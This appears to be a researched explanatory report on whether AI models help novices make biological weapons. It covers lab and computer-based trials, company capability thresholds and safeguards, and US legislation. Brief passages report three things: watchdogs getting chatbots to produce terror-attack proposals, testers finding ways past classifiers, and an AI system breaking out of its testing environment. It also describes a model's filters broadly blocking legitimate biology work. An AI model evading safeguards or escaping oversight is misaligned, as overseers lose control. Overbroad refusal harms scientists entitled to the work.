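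The best result for AI was in growing cells. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance among all the volunteers, but was significant among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions. People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner. These results suggest that AI helped, but the evidence isn't strong, because the researchers examined several tasks and one could show a significant difference by chance. People also don't drop out at random, so those who stayed may not be as evenly matched as the original groups.

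Hong and colleagues also looked at how far people got before they stopped. They divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of the AI group than of the other group had got that far. These are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because everyone who reaches a late step in a task has already passed the earlier ones. Still, the researchers estimated that the AI group was probably ahead on each of the four tasks, with probabilities ranging from 81 to 96 per cent.

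Finally, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, which includes the possibility that AI didn't help. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had completed the tasks, so it is weaker evidence than the measure they had registered in advance. Together, the results suggest that the models helped a little and make a very large benefit unlikely.

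### Why the models didn't help more

The models were often wrong about the DNA task. People with AI asked for their materials sooner than those without it, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects to the idea that a chatbot can coach beginners partly because a novice can't easily spot such mistakes.

The results also give some support to another of her objections, that some skills are hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn to keep cells free of contamination, or to recognise healthy ones, more easily by watching someone than by reading text. But more than half of the volunteers without AI managed to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor.

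The volunteers may also have used the models badly. They sent an average of 23 messages a day, but 40 per cent of them never uploaded a picture. A photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. However, the people who used the models most did no better at growing cells. As the weeks passed, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

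Most experts had expected more participants to succeed. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict the outcome. The median forecast was that 12 per cent would complete the main tasks without AI and 27 per cent with it. The 17 virologists were the least accurate, at 30 and 40 per cent. The "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, came closest, at 8 and 16 per cent.

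The groups are small, so their order could partly be luck. But virologists may plausibly underestimate how hard their work is for a beginner, as the weapons scientists in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's research did. The experts behind Amodei's evidence in 2023 may have made the same mistake.

### Biology at a computer

Novices gained far more from AI on tasks that involved no laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities published in February 2026, covers 57 novices and eight sets of difficult problems, some multiple-choice and others involving programming. Models released at about the same time as those in the laboratory trial raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to more than 17 per cent.

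Accuracy was about three and a half times as high with AI, a large gain that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers describe this as "4.16 times more accurate", and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, repeats the figure. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, which is the odds of a right answer with AI divided by the odds of a right answer without it.

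Experts had taken four of the eight tests, and novices with AI beat them on three. On a test of practical virology, for example, the novices scored 28 per cent and the experts 22 per cent. The experts had no AI, though, and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. On the fourth test, in molecular biology, the experts scored 33 per cent and the novices 25 per cent.

The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help. On the same molecular biology test, models alone scored 49 per cent, about twice as much as novices who could consult models. So the novices either didn't ask for the right help or didn't use it, and the laboratory volunteers may have had the same trouble.

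The one exception among the eight tests was a long virology problem, on which people with AI scored 53 per cent and people without it 58 per cent, which is not a meaningful difference. The organisers had given everyone the most important scientific paper at the start. If AI helps mostly by finding and selecting information, this would have removed most of its advantage. That explanation is only a guess, because the organisers had also left out part of the instructions by mistake and some models had refused to answer.

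The study was less strict than the laboratory trial. Ten participants switched between working with AI and without it from one task to the next, instead of being assigned at random. Some participants found test questions online. These flaws could have changed the size of the effect, but they probably don't account for all of it, because the AI group did better on seven of the eight tests.

The two sets of results are compatible because a correct answer from the model completes a task at a computer, while a person in a laboratory still has to do the physical work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* likewise concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital work. The computer study supports Amodei's claim that AI can supply missing knowledge, but the laboratory trial gives much less support to the further claim that many more people could then use that knowledge.

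### How much a null result can show

Before the trial, Hong and colleagues expected about 19 per cent of people to complete the main tasks without AI and 40 per cent with it. Far fewer did, which left the trial with only a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting one that tripled them. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that AI did not give a huge benefit, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

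The trial also measured AI's effect on the average novice, whereas Amodei warned about the number of people who could carry out an attack. That number could grow even if the average person remained incapable. If AI raised the share of people who could do the laboratory work from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, a trial of 153 people would almost certainly miss the increase, but in a large population it would mean many more capable people.

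Another limitation is the age of the models. The trial was under way on 25 July 2025, exactly two years after the hearing, so it tested AI at the start of the period Amodei had named. By December 2026 those models were more than a year old. In a post for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, one of the trial's senior authors wrote that companies had released four new frontier models during the trial. Preparing and running it had taken four people more than a year and cost 1.9 million dollars. He proposed a new trial about every six months, because companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

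He also warned that such trials may underestimate what people could do with the same models elsewhere. The volunteers could use AI only during their sessions, but a determined person could practise for months. Other companies might also build tools that make a model easier to use.

The harmless tasks could make the risk look larger or smaller than it is. The organisers provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and let people do the tasks separately. An attacker would have to arrange the laboratory and materials and complete the whole project, probably in secret, and would be less likely to succeed with or without AI. But the tasks used ordinary laboratory methods, so the volunteers without AI had plenty of good videos and guides to turn to. A model might make more difference where public help is scarcer.

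People with some training might benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and notice more of the mistakes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests this. METR's post calls for trials with experts to begin soon, although these will be harder to organise because experts are difficult to recruit and success is harder to define in original research than in a standard procedure. Hong and colleagues found no sign that previous experience of biology changed how much AI helped their volunteers to grow cells, but none of them had much experience.

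Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of similar size using 2026 models. In September, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still relied on Hong and colleagues for its evidence about novices doing laboratory work. After seeing the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7 per cent of people with AI to complete the main tasks if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030.

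The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Learning the trial's results lowered their median estimate from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. They said it would be 0.7 per cent if a repeat of the trial found that 25 per cent of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 5 per cent of those without it.

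## What do tests of the newest models show, and how are those models restricted?

Since the middle of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have treated their most capable models as if they could help people with little training make a known biological weapon. Both companies did so because their tests could no longer rule this out, though neither says it has proved it. Anthropic also has a higher threshold, for models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon. In November 2026, it judged that its strongest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was still below that threshold.

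### How a company decides

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company has said it will add stronger protections. Anthropic defines its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI in its Preparedness Framework. When they release a major model, both companies publish a system card, a report on how they tested the model and what they concluded.

A model reaches CB-1, the lower threshold on Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026), if it could substantially help a person with only basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon that already exists. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives an undergraduate STEM degree as an example of such training. That person starts with more knowledge than the "unskilled" attacker in Bartz's Reuters story. OpenAI's equivalent is a rating of "High", for a model that could meaningfully help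 a novice cause severe biological harm.

Anthropic's higher threshold, CB-2, concerns weapons that nobody has made before. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 says a model reaches this threshold if it can functionally replace rare expert talent. The company considers the scarcity of that talent the main obstacle to developing such weapons.

Many test results don't show whether a model gives significant help, so a company can't use them to rule a danger in or out. For example, the results of the laboratory trial of 153 novices were compatible both with no benefit from AI and with a doubling of the success rate. If a company had defined significant help as doubling the success rate, it could not have determined from the trial whether the models gave that much help.

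Anthropic explained in May 2025 that its policy required stronger protections if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet established that the model was far enough below it. That is a sensible rule for a danger this serious, but it means that added protections alone don't prove a model is dangerous.

The tests can understate or overstate what a model can do. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) calls its results a lower bound, because someone who worked with the model longer or differently might get more out of it than the testers did. But a model that can browse the internet may score too high by finding a test's answers online instead of working them out. OpenAI also warned that its margins of error could be too narrow when a test has few questions.

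Companies test some models more thoroughly than others. Anthropic used only automated tests in this area for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October 2026, because it was much less capable than the company's best models. Anthropic also has experts probe its strongest models and runs exercises with human participants, which take much longer.

### The precautionary decisions of 2025

In February 2025 Anthropic judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet far enough below the lower threshold to release it with ordinary protections, though the model had improved on some of the relevant tasks. Claude Opus 4, released in May, did clearly better on several tests, and some outside experts who tested it told Anthropic that it behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, had improved only modestly, and Anthropic kept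 it under the ordinary protections.

Anthropic wrote that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3, but could not rule this out. It applied them partly to be ready before they became necessary and partly to find their faults. It reserved the right to remove them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. It did rule out the need for the next level.

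Anthropic published some of the evidence that September. In its trials, people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and biodefence experts marked the plans. Participants with Claude 4 models, particularly Opus 4, scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans contained substantially fewer critical failures. The versions of Claude in the trials had no safeguards. Anthropic called such written exercises imperfect proxies because they leave out practical skill, materials and persistence.

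OpenAI reached a similar decision on 17 July 2025, almost two years after Amodei's testimony. It rated ChatGPT agent, which can carry out research and operate websites on a user's behalf, "High" for biology and chemistry. This was the first OpenAI model to get that rating, though the company said it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee as saying that a release without comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible", although he couldn't say for sure that the model would enable a novice to do severe harm. The following month, OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same rating, with almost the same caveat.

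*Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, recommended OpenAI's precautionary rating as a model for other developers. The recommendation was praise for how the company had handled its uncertainty and adds no evidence about what the model could do.

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by a large group of experts chaired by Bengio, describes the same pattern in the industry. It found that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models might meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

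Anthropic made its decision two months before the start of the period Amodei had named, and OpenAI made its own just before that start, so the timing fits his warning well. But he had spoken of AI filling in every missing piece, and the companies' findings were weaker, since a model could give a person significant help and still leave several pieces missing.

### Tests against human experts

The clearest results come from question-and-answer tests. By early 2025, Claude had overtaken specialists on a virology troubleshooting test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. That spring, SecureBio reported that OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 per cent of the virologists who took the test, each of whom had answered questions suited to their own experience. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) stated that Claude Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly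 complex biological tasks and provide operational support on others.

The models do not outperform experts at every task. In March 2025 Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet outperformed its human comparison group at planning one common kind of DNA work and nearly matched the group at understanding laboratory protocols, but was still worse at interpreting scientific figures. That weakness could matter to a beginner who needs to know what a result means.

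Models have since improved in smaller steps on some tests. On a protein design test that Anthropic reported in September 2026, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 46.0 per cent, compared with 42.4 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 40.4 per cent for Mythos 5. The three models scored between 48.0 and 49.3 per cent at choosing which designs to test first in a laboratory. Both skills are useful for drug research.

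Government institutes have also tested models before release. Anthropic said that the American and British institutes had examined Claude 3.7 Sonnet and that it used their analysis when choosing the model's level of protection. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that leading models had become better than scientists with doctorates at helping to solve laboratory problems. The institutes don't sell the models, so their findings are more credible than a company's. But they publish far less about biology than they know, for the same reason that Anthropic kept its 2023 results private.

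All these tests measure how well a model answers questions, not whether a person could use the answers, so Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection about tacit knowledge applies to them. The laboratory trial gives her objection some support, because its models already did very well on written tests but made little difference to the main result. Anthropic accepts the basic point, and wrote in 2025 that judging the risk takes more than knowing how a model performs on a quiz.

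The objection means that a high score on a written test isn't good evidence that a model is dangerous, because knowledge is only one of the things an attacker needs. The tests can still provide good evidence of safety, since a model that fails basic questions about virology is unlikely to guide anyone through a difficult project. As the models outscored the experts, the companies lost their easiest way to show that a model was safe, which explains much of the change in their decisions in 2025.

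*Section 2*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, records that the model had reached the top of many of Anthropic's specific tests by the spring of 2026. Tests that every new model passes can't distinguish between those models. The notes also describe a new version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in February 2026, which puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on regular reports about the overall risk. This leaves more to the company's judgement, though the company was probably already using its judgement to decide difficult cases.

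### The higher threshold in 2026

In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for more sophisticated attackers, which covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme, according to its list of policy changes. The company changed the wording in 2026. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that the threshold had referred to helping teams with moderate resources and expert support, but now requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon.

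Anthropic calls the change a clarification, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists it among the year's updates to the policy. But the new wording appears to set a higher threshold, because a model could save an expert team months of work without being able to replace the team's best member.

In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below the higher threshold, but described the decision as much less clear than for earlier models. It thought the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Under the older wording of the threshold, a model like that might have crossed it.

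Anthropic still added protections. It released the model in two forms and blocked biology tasks in the version for general use, Claude Fable 5, according to the system card (Anthropic, 2026). *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* (2026) argues that this was part of a pattern in which companies make many of their real decisions before a model has clearly crossed a threshold. It proposes keeping the thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on which obstacles a model has made easier to overcome.

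Anthropic's releases that autumn showed why such levels might help, because the company restricted two models differently even though both fell between the same two thresholds. It treated Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, and judged both to be below the higher one. It gave Opus 5.5 broader safeguards that also restrict biology research with both good and harmful uses, while Sonnet 5.5 got the narrower safeguards designed for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic did this because it estimated that Sonnet 5.5 was well behind Opus 5.5 at developing anything new.

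The September decision on Opus 5.5 also shows that Anthropic had become little more certain about the lower threshold since Opus 4. It placed Opus 5.5 above the threshold because the model was about as capable as earlier ones that the company had "conservatively" placed there. In discussing Mythos 5.1, released the same month, Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether any model had passed the threshold. The company had sounded surer in August, when it wrote that its assessments showed Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, including capabilities they "could not find anywhere else". This resembles Amodei's testimony about knowledge missing from Google and textbooks, but Anthropic again gave no example that an outsider could check.

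Experts who tested Opus 5.5 found the same weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold. Opus 5.5 struggled to produce original ideas, sometimes misrepresented research because it had relied on a paper's abstract, and made scientific errors that users without the right expertise failed to notice. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had made a similar point about novices who can't tell good advice from bad, but these users had scientific training and were working outside their speciality.

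### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the doubt about sudden jumps

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and again found it below the higher threshold. In one exercise, participants used the model on demanding research problems for 16 hours. One scenario involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another rare-earth metals. Experts then marked the participants' reports.

The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in the time allowed without the model. But no report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing research and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

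Those results suggest that the model saved a lot of time on work that still wasn't good enough. However, the 15 days is the graders' estimate, and the participants were giving their opinion of a task they had attempted only with the model. Some teams also had technical trouble with the software, which could have lowered their scores for reasons mostly unrelated to the model's ability.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI and has reviewed many system cards, agreed with the decision. But he wanted Anthropic to say what kind of higher score would have crossed the threshold, and he described such decisions as "ultimately a function of vibes". He thinks the company gathers a lot of data, sees that the numbers have risen moderately, and then decides by feel, usually well.

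He was more worried about a model that improves sharply. He wrote that someone will eventually find a way to overcome the failings that hold these models back, and he wasn't convinced that Anthropic's method would reveal this in advance. The worry is reasonable, because if a model already has the knowledge and mainly lacks judgement, better judgement could suddenly make its other abilities much more useful. Amodei had made a similar point in 2023, when he said that specific abilities are hard to predict.

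Anthropic can reply that Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 all showed the same weaknesses, which is some evidence that the weaknesses are persistent. But those three models came out within about ten weeks of one another, so they are limited evidence about the next year. Intermediate warning levels would help most if change is gradual. Keeping strong safeguards on models that are still below the threshold, as Anthropic has been doing, would be more useful against a sudden jump.

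### Filters, monitoring and protected weights

The protections that Anthropic introduced with Opus 4 have several layers. The company still trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Classifiers scan users' requests and the model's answers, and can stop an answer partway through. Slower systems check conversations afterwards for misuse that the classifiers missed. Anthropic also pays outsiders to report weaknesses so that it can fix them.

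The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. Experts had told Anthropic that an attacker would need repeated help over a long time, so the company concentrated on making that kind of help hard to get, rather than on blocking every isolated fact already in common reference works. The classifiers aren't perfect, and testers have found some ways past them, which the company says it has fixed.

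OpenAI's protections for ChatGPT agent were broadly similar. The model refuses requests that might be intended to help someone produce a biological weapon, and a monitoring system flags suspicious requests for experts to review.

The other part of the stricter standard protects the model's weights from theft, with more than 100 security controls. Anthropic requires two people to approve certain actions and limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them at that speed, which gives staff a chance to notice. Anthropic aimed these measures mainly at criminals and other non-state groups, and it did not claim that they would stop the most capable governments.

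None of this shows that the safeguards work against every kind of request. In November 2026, CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* reported that government watchdogs had gotten ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to produce proposals for a terrorist attack in the United States. CBS's summary doesn't mention biological weapons, so the finding is evidence about attack planning in general rather than biology.

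### What Fable 5's filters cost biologists

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it blocked almost all questions about biology. A less capable model answered the blocked requests instead. Anthropic said it had deliberately set the safeguards conservatively and that they activated in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. The safeguards were a small nuisance for most customers, but a biologist would have run into them constantly.

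Anthropic defended the decision as a way to release the model sooner. Refining the filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including programmers. The company also argued that good and harmful biology often look alike. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom.

Most of the people stopped by even a fairly accurate filter will be innocent, because so few users intend harm. Suppose one biology request in 100,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches 95 per cent of those while wrongly stopping 1 per cent of the rest. Out of ten million requests, it would stop 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 100,000 harmless ones. A company can stop fewer harmless requests by training the filter to make finer distinctions, or by letting more requests through, which may mean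 missing more dangerous ones.

On 7 August Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the rules that define forbidden and permitted content, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the new classifier diverted biology requests about 85 per cent less often. People could now ask Fable 5 to explain a laboratory result or a symptom, and doctors could use it for more of their clinical work. Anthropic said it had checked that the classifier would still generally stop harmful requests, but did not publish how often it did.

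Professional scientists gained much less. Fable 5 continued to divert questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules to a weaker model, even though scientists paid the same price as programmers. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, which are among the fields where Amodei has said AI could do the most good.

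Claude Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations doing beneficial biomedical research to apply for it through a verification programme. No filter can replace this check, because a specialist's request can look entirely ordinary, as the accounts that Anthropic banned in 2026 showed. The company has to know something about the person to judge such a request.

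Vetting has drawbacks. A well-known hospital can prove that it is legitimate more easily than a new company or a small laboratory in a country Anthropic knows little about. A verified scientist could also misuse the access, as the FBI believes Bruce Ivins misused his access to a government laboratory in 2001. But far fewer people would have the less restricted model, and Anthropic would know who they were.

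### Open-weight models

Almost all of these safeguards stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights, which is why open models came up at the 2023 hearing. Amodei worried more about future open models than about those then available, and Bengio wanted developers to stop releasing large ones. In the transcript published by Hendrix, Bengio asked governments to work on four things, the first of which was limiting who has access to powerful systems.

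There are also good arguments for open-weight models. Independent researchers can examine them for dangers without asking the developer's permission. A hospital can run one on its own computers and keep its patients' records there. Open models also reduce the power of the largest companies, which was Josh Hawley's main concern at the hearing. Fable 5's filters stop it from discussing virology with biologists whom Anthropic hasn't verified, and they may find a slightly weaker open model more useful.

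The United States government has taken these benefits seriously. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, concluded that there wasn't yet enough evidence to justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew. It reasoned largely from marginal risk, the danger an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and libraries. The idea of uplift is based on the same comparison.

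Some developers have tried to make open models safer before publishing them, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training text so that the model never learns it. Amodei pointed out in 2023 that teaching a model to refuse leaves the knowledge in place. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. It also tested altered versions to estimate how dangerous someone else might make the models, and concluded that even those versions did not reach its "High" rating.

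Researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested the idea more directly that month in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), training models from scratch with and without text on sensitive biology. The filtered models performed much worse on that subject and about as well as the others on general tasks. The models were small, however. A developer also has to decide in advance which parts of biology are too dangerous to include. Removing too little gives weak protection, while removing a great deal makes the model less useful to the scientists who benefit from openness. Filtering also doesn't affect models that other developers have already published.

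In late 2026 the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the leading closed ones. Opus 4, the first model for which Anthropic could not rule out significant help with making biological weapons, is now a year and a half old. If open models are as close to closed ones in biology as they are in general, the best of them have probably passed the level at which Anthropic and OpenAI decided strict safeguards were necessary. They might be further behind in biology, particularly if their developers filtered the training text, and general benchmarks don't measure that gap.

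Smaller models are catching up too. In October 2026 Anthropic treated Haiku 5.5, its fast, cheap model for routine work, as having reached the lower threshold. Seventeen months earlier, only its largest model had come close enough to worry the company. Anthropic can put filters around Haiku because it runs the model on computers it controls. If another developer publishes a similarly capable model for others to run, the guardrails in Amodei's written forecast will have to be built into the model or exist outside AI, such as in DNA suppliers' checks on their customers.

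## Which of Amodei's requests to Congress have become law?

Congress has not passed the law Dario Amodei most wanted in July 2023, which would require AI companies to safety-test their models before release. Presidents Biden and Trump have acted on parts of his other requests, but through orders and regulations that a later president can withdraw. California and New York have passed frontier-model laws that mostly require companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. A bill on DNA synthesis screening, which Amodei did not ask for in 2023 but has since supported, does not appear to have become law.

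### The three requests

In his written testimony, Amodei first asked the government to secure the AI supply chain, from the machines that make chips to the trained models on companies' servers. He considered the theft or careless release of a model a kind of export. He wanted strict cybersecurity standards for every company that holds a frontier model, including his own.

He also asked for a "testing and auditing regime" for new and more powerful models, which he compared to cars and aeroplanes, machines that are useful but can kill people if badly designed. A model would have to pass tests before release and at regular points during training, so that the developer could deal with a danger before going further. Tests for national security dangers, such as the misuse of biology, would come first. Amodei thought it natural for government and outside groups to take the lead in that area. Some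 companies had just promised the White House to do this kind of testing, but he wanted a law that set mandatory standards for all models.

Amodei warned that strict standards might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", and said this "may be a necessary outcome". He hoped instead that companies would compete to be the first to meet them.

His last request was for money to research how to test AI, because methods for testing AI were far less developed than those for testing aircraft. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, oversee the work. He also supported a proposed National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers outside the large companies the means to study AI.

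Amodei thought the requests depended on one another. Controls on chips would give the United States enough of a lead to impose strict tests on its own companies, and better measurement would make the tests meaningful. If he was right, letting that lead shrink would increase the pressure to relax the tests.

### Chips and model weights

The United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, nine months before the hearing, so Amodei was asking it to keep and extend an existing policy. The Biden administration tightened the rules in October 2023. In January 2025, in its last days, it issued a much broader rule that covered chip sales to most of the world and the weights of the most advanced closed models. This rule was the closest the government came to treating a trained model as an export, as Amodei had proposed.

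The Trump administration dropped the broader rule in May 2025. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved customers in China if the government received 25 per cent of the revenue. Because both administrations made these changes without a new vote in Congress, the policy could be loosened as quickly as it had been tightened.

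Nvidia had disputed the idea behind the controls from the start. Its chief scientist, William Dally, told a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on 12 September 2023 that no nation "controls a chokepoint to AI development". Nvidia had a strong interest in that view because export restrictions reduce its sales. But if Dally was right, the controls would gain less time than Amodei hoped. Chinese companies' best open-weight models are now only months behind the leading closed ones, though nobody knows how much smaller the gap would have been without the controls.

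Congress has set no cybersecurity standard for the companies that store frontier models. Anthropic voluntarily added protections to its model weights in 2025.

### Blumenthal and Hawley's framework

Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senators who led the July hearing, published a framework for legislation that September. It combined measures Blumenthal had suggested in July, including licences for high-risk AI work, an independent regulator and a right to sue AI companies. Licensing goes further than testing because the regulator can also judge the company and take away its permission to operate.

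Blumenthal told the September hearing that he hoped for legislation by the end of 2023. "There will be regulation," he said, and the only question was how soon and what kind. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, supported an independent agency and licences for advanced models and high-risk uses. Dally accepted that some high-risk services might need stricter licensing, but said that existing laws already covered many uses of AI. He also called uncontrollable general AI "science fiction". Blumenthal addressed the point about existing laws in his opening statement, saying that the country has safety rules for aircraft and drugs, but nobody concludes from this that medical devices need none.

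The framework didn't become law. Two years later, in September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have the Energy Department test advanced models. Amodei had suggested NIST, but the department is a sensible place for tests whose results are too dangerous to publish, because its national laboratories already handle nuclear secrets.

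Besides weapons, the bill's programme would assess the risk of losing control of a system and of damage to civil liberties, competition and the labour market, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). It will be harder to write a test for damage to the labour market than for knowledge of virology. Blumenthal was still asking colleagues to support the bill at a hearing on 30 September 2026.

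### Presidential orders and the testing centre

President Biden did more than Congress to carry out the testing request. On 30 October 2023 he signed an executive order requiring companies to tell the government when they trained a very large model, and to share the results of their red-team tests. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. The order didn't require a model to pass any test before release.

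Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Since no law required the reports, the companies' duty to provide them ended too.

The government's testing centre has lasted longer. After Biden's order, the Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute at NIST, and in August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to new models before release. Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Amodei's request for NIST to lead on measurement has come closest to being met. But the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* notes that the centre exists by Lutnick's decision and that Congress has not written it into law. Companies can also refuse to take part in the testing.

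An executive order in early June 2026 continued the voluntary approach by setting up federal reviews of frontier models that companies could choose to join, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026). On 29 September Trump met AI executives at the White House, where they signed safety commitments that he called "morally binding". These commitments are no easier to enforce than the promises companies made to Biden in 2023.

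### California and New York

The only general laws on frontier models that American companies have to follow are state laws. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

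New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident.

These laws carry out part of Amodei's testing request. A company has to publish a plan explaining how it assesses dangers, and it can get into legal trouble for ignoring that plan. But the company chooses most of the tests and decides what counts as a good result, and the state doesn't approve the model before release. A company with an honest but weak plan could follow the law and still release a dangerous model.

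### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill on frontier models in late 2026 began as a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it on 4 June. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, by Samp, Tobey and colleagues, describes a 269-page draft that combined outside audits with pre-emption, meaning federal law would override certain state AI laws. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the pre-emption. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called pre-emption a "non-starter".

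Obernolte and Trahan cut the draft down and introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four other members of the House, two from each party. The sponsors' announcement, Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), quotes all six on why the bill is needed, and none mentions biological weapons. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. As at the 2023 hearing, legislators of both parties were worried about AI but focused on things other than biology.

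The bill covers biology. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage. A model could contribute by, for example, giving "assistance that is not publicly available" to someone developing or releasing a biological weapon. The bill excludes information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

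That puts the idea of uplift into legal language, and it resembles Amodei's 2023 claim about knowledge that people couldn't find on Google. But the exclusion could be hard to apply, for example when a model gathers facts from 50 obscure papers and explains them to a beginner. The company and the government might disagree about whether that counts, because each fact is public but the explanation isn't.

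The bill's requirements increase with the size of the company:

- Every developer of a frontier model must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework and pay an outside auditor to check every year that it follows it.
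- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also hire an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether its precautions are good enough.

An auditor checks whether a company took the precautions it said it would, while a licensed organisation would also judge whether they were enough. Applicants for a licence would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry and describe their staff's qualifications. These requirements would partly answer Blumenthal's 2023 question of whether the law should let a company use graduate students to test for biological dangers.

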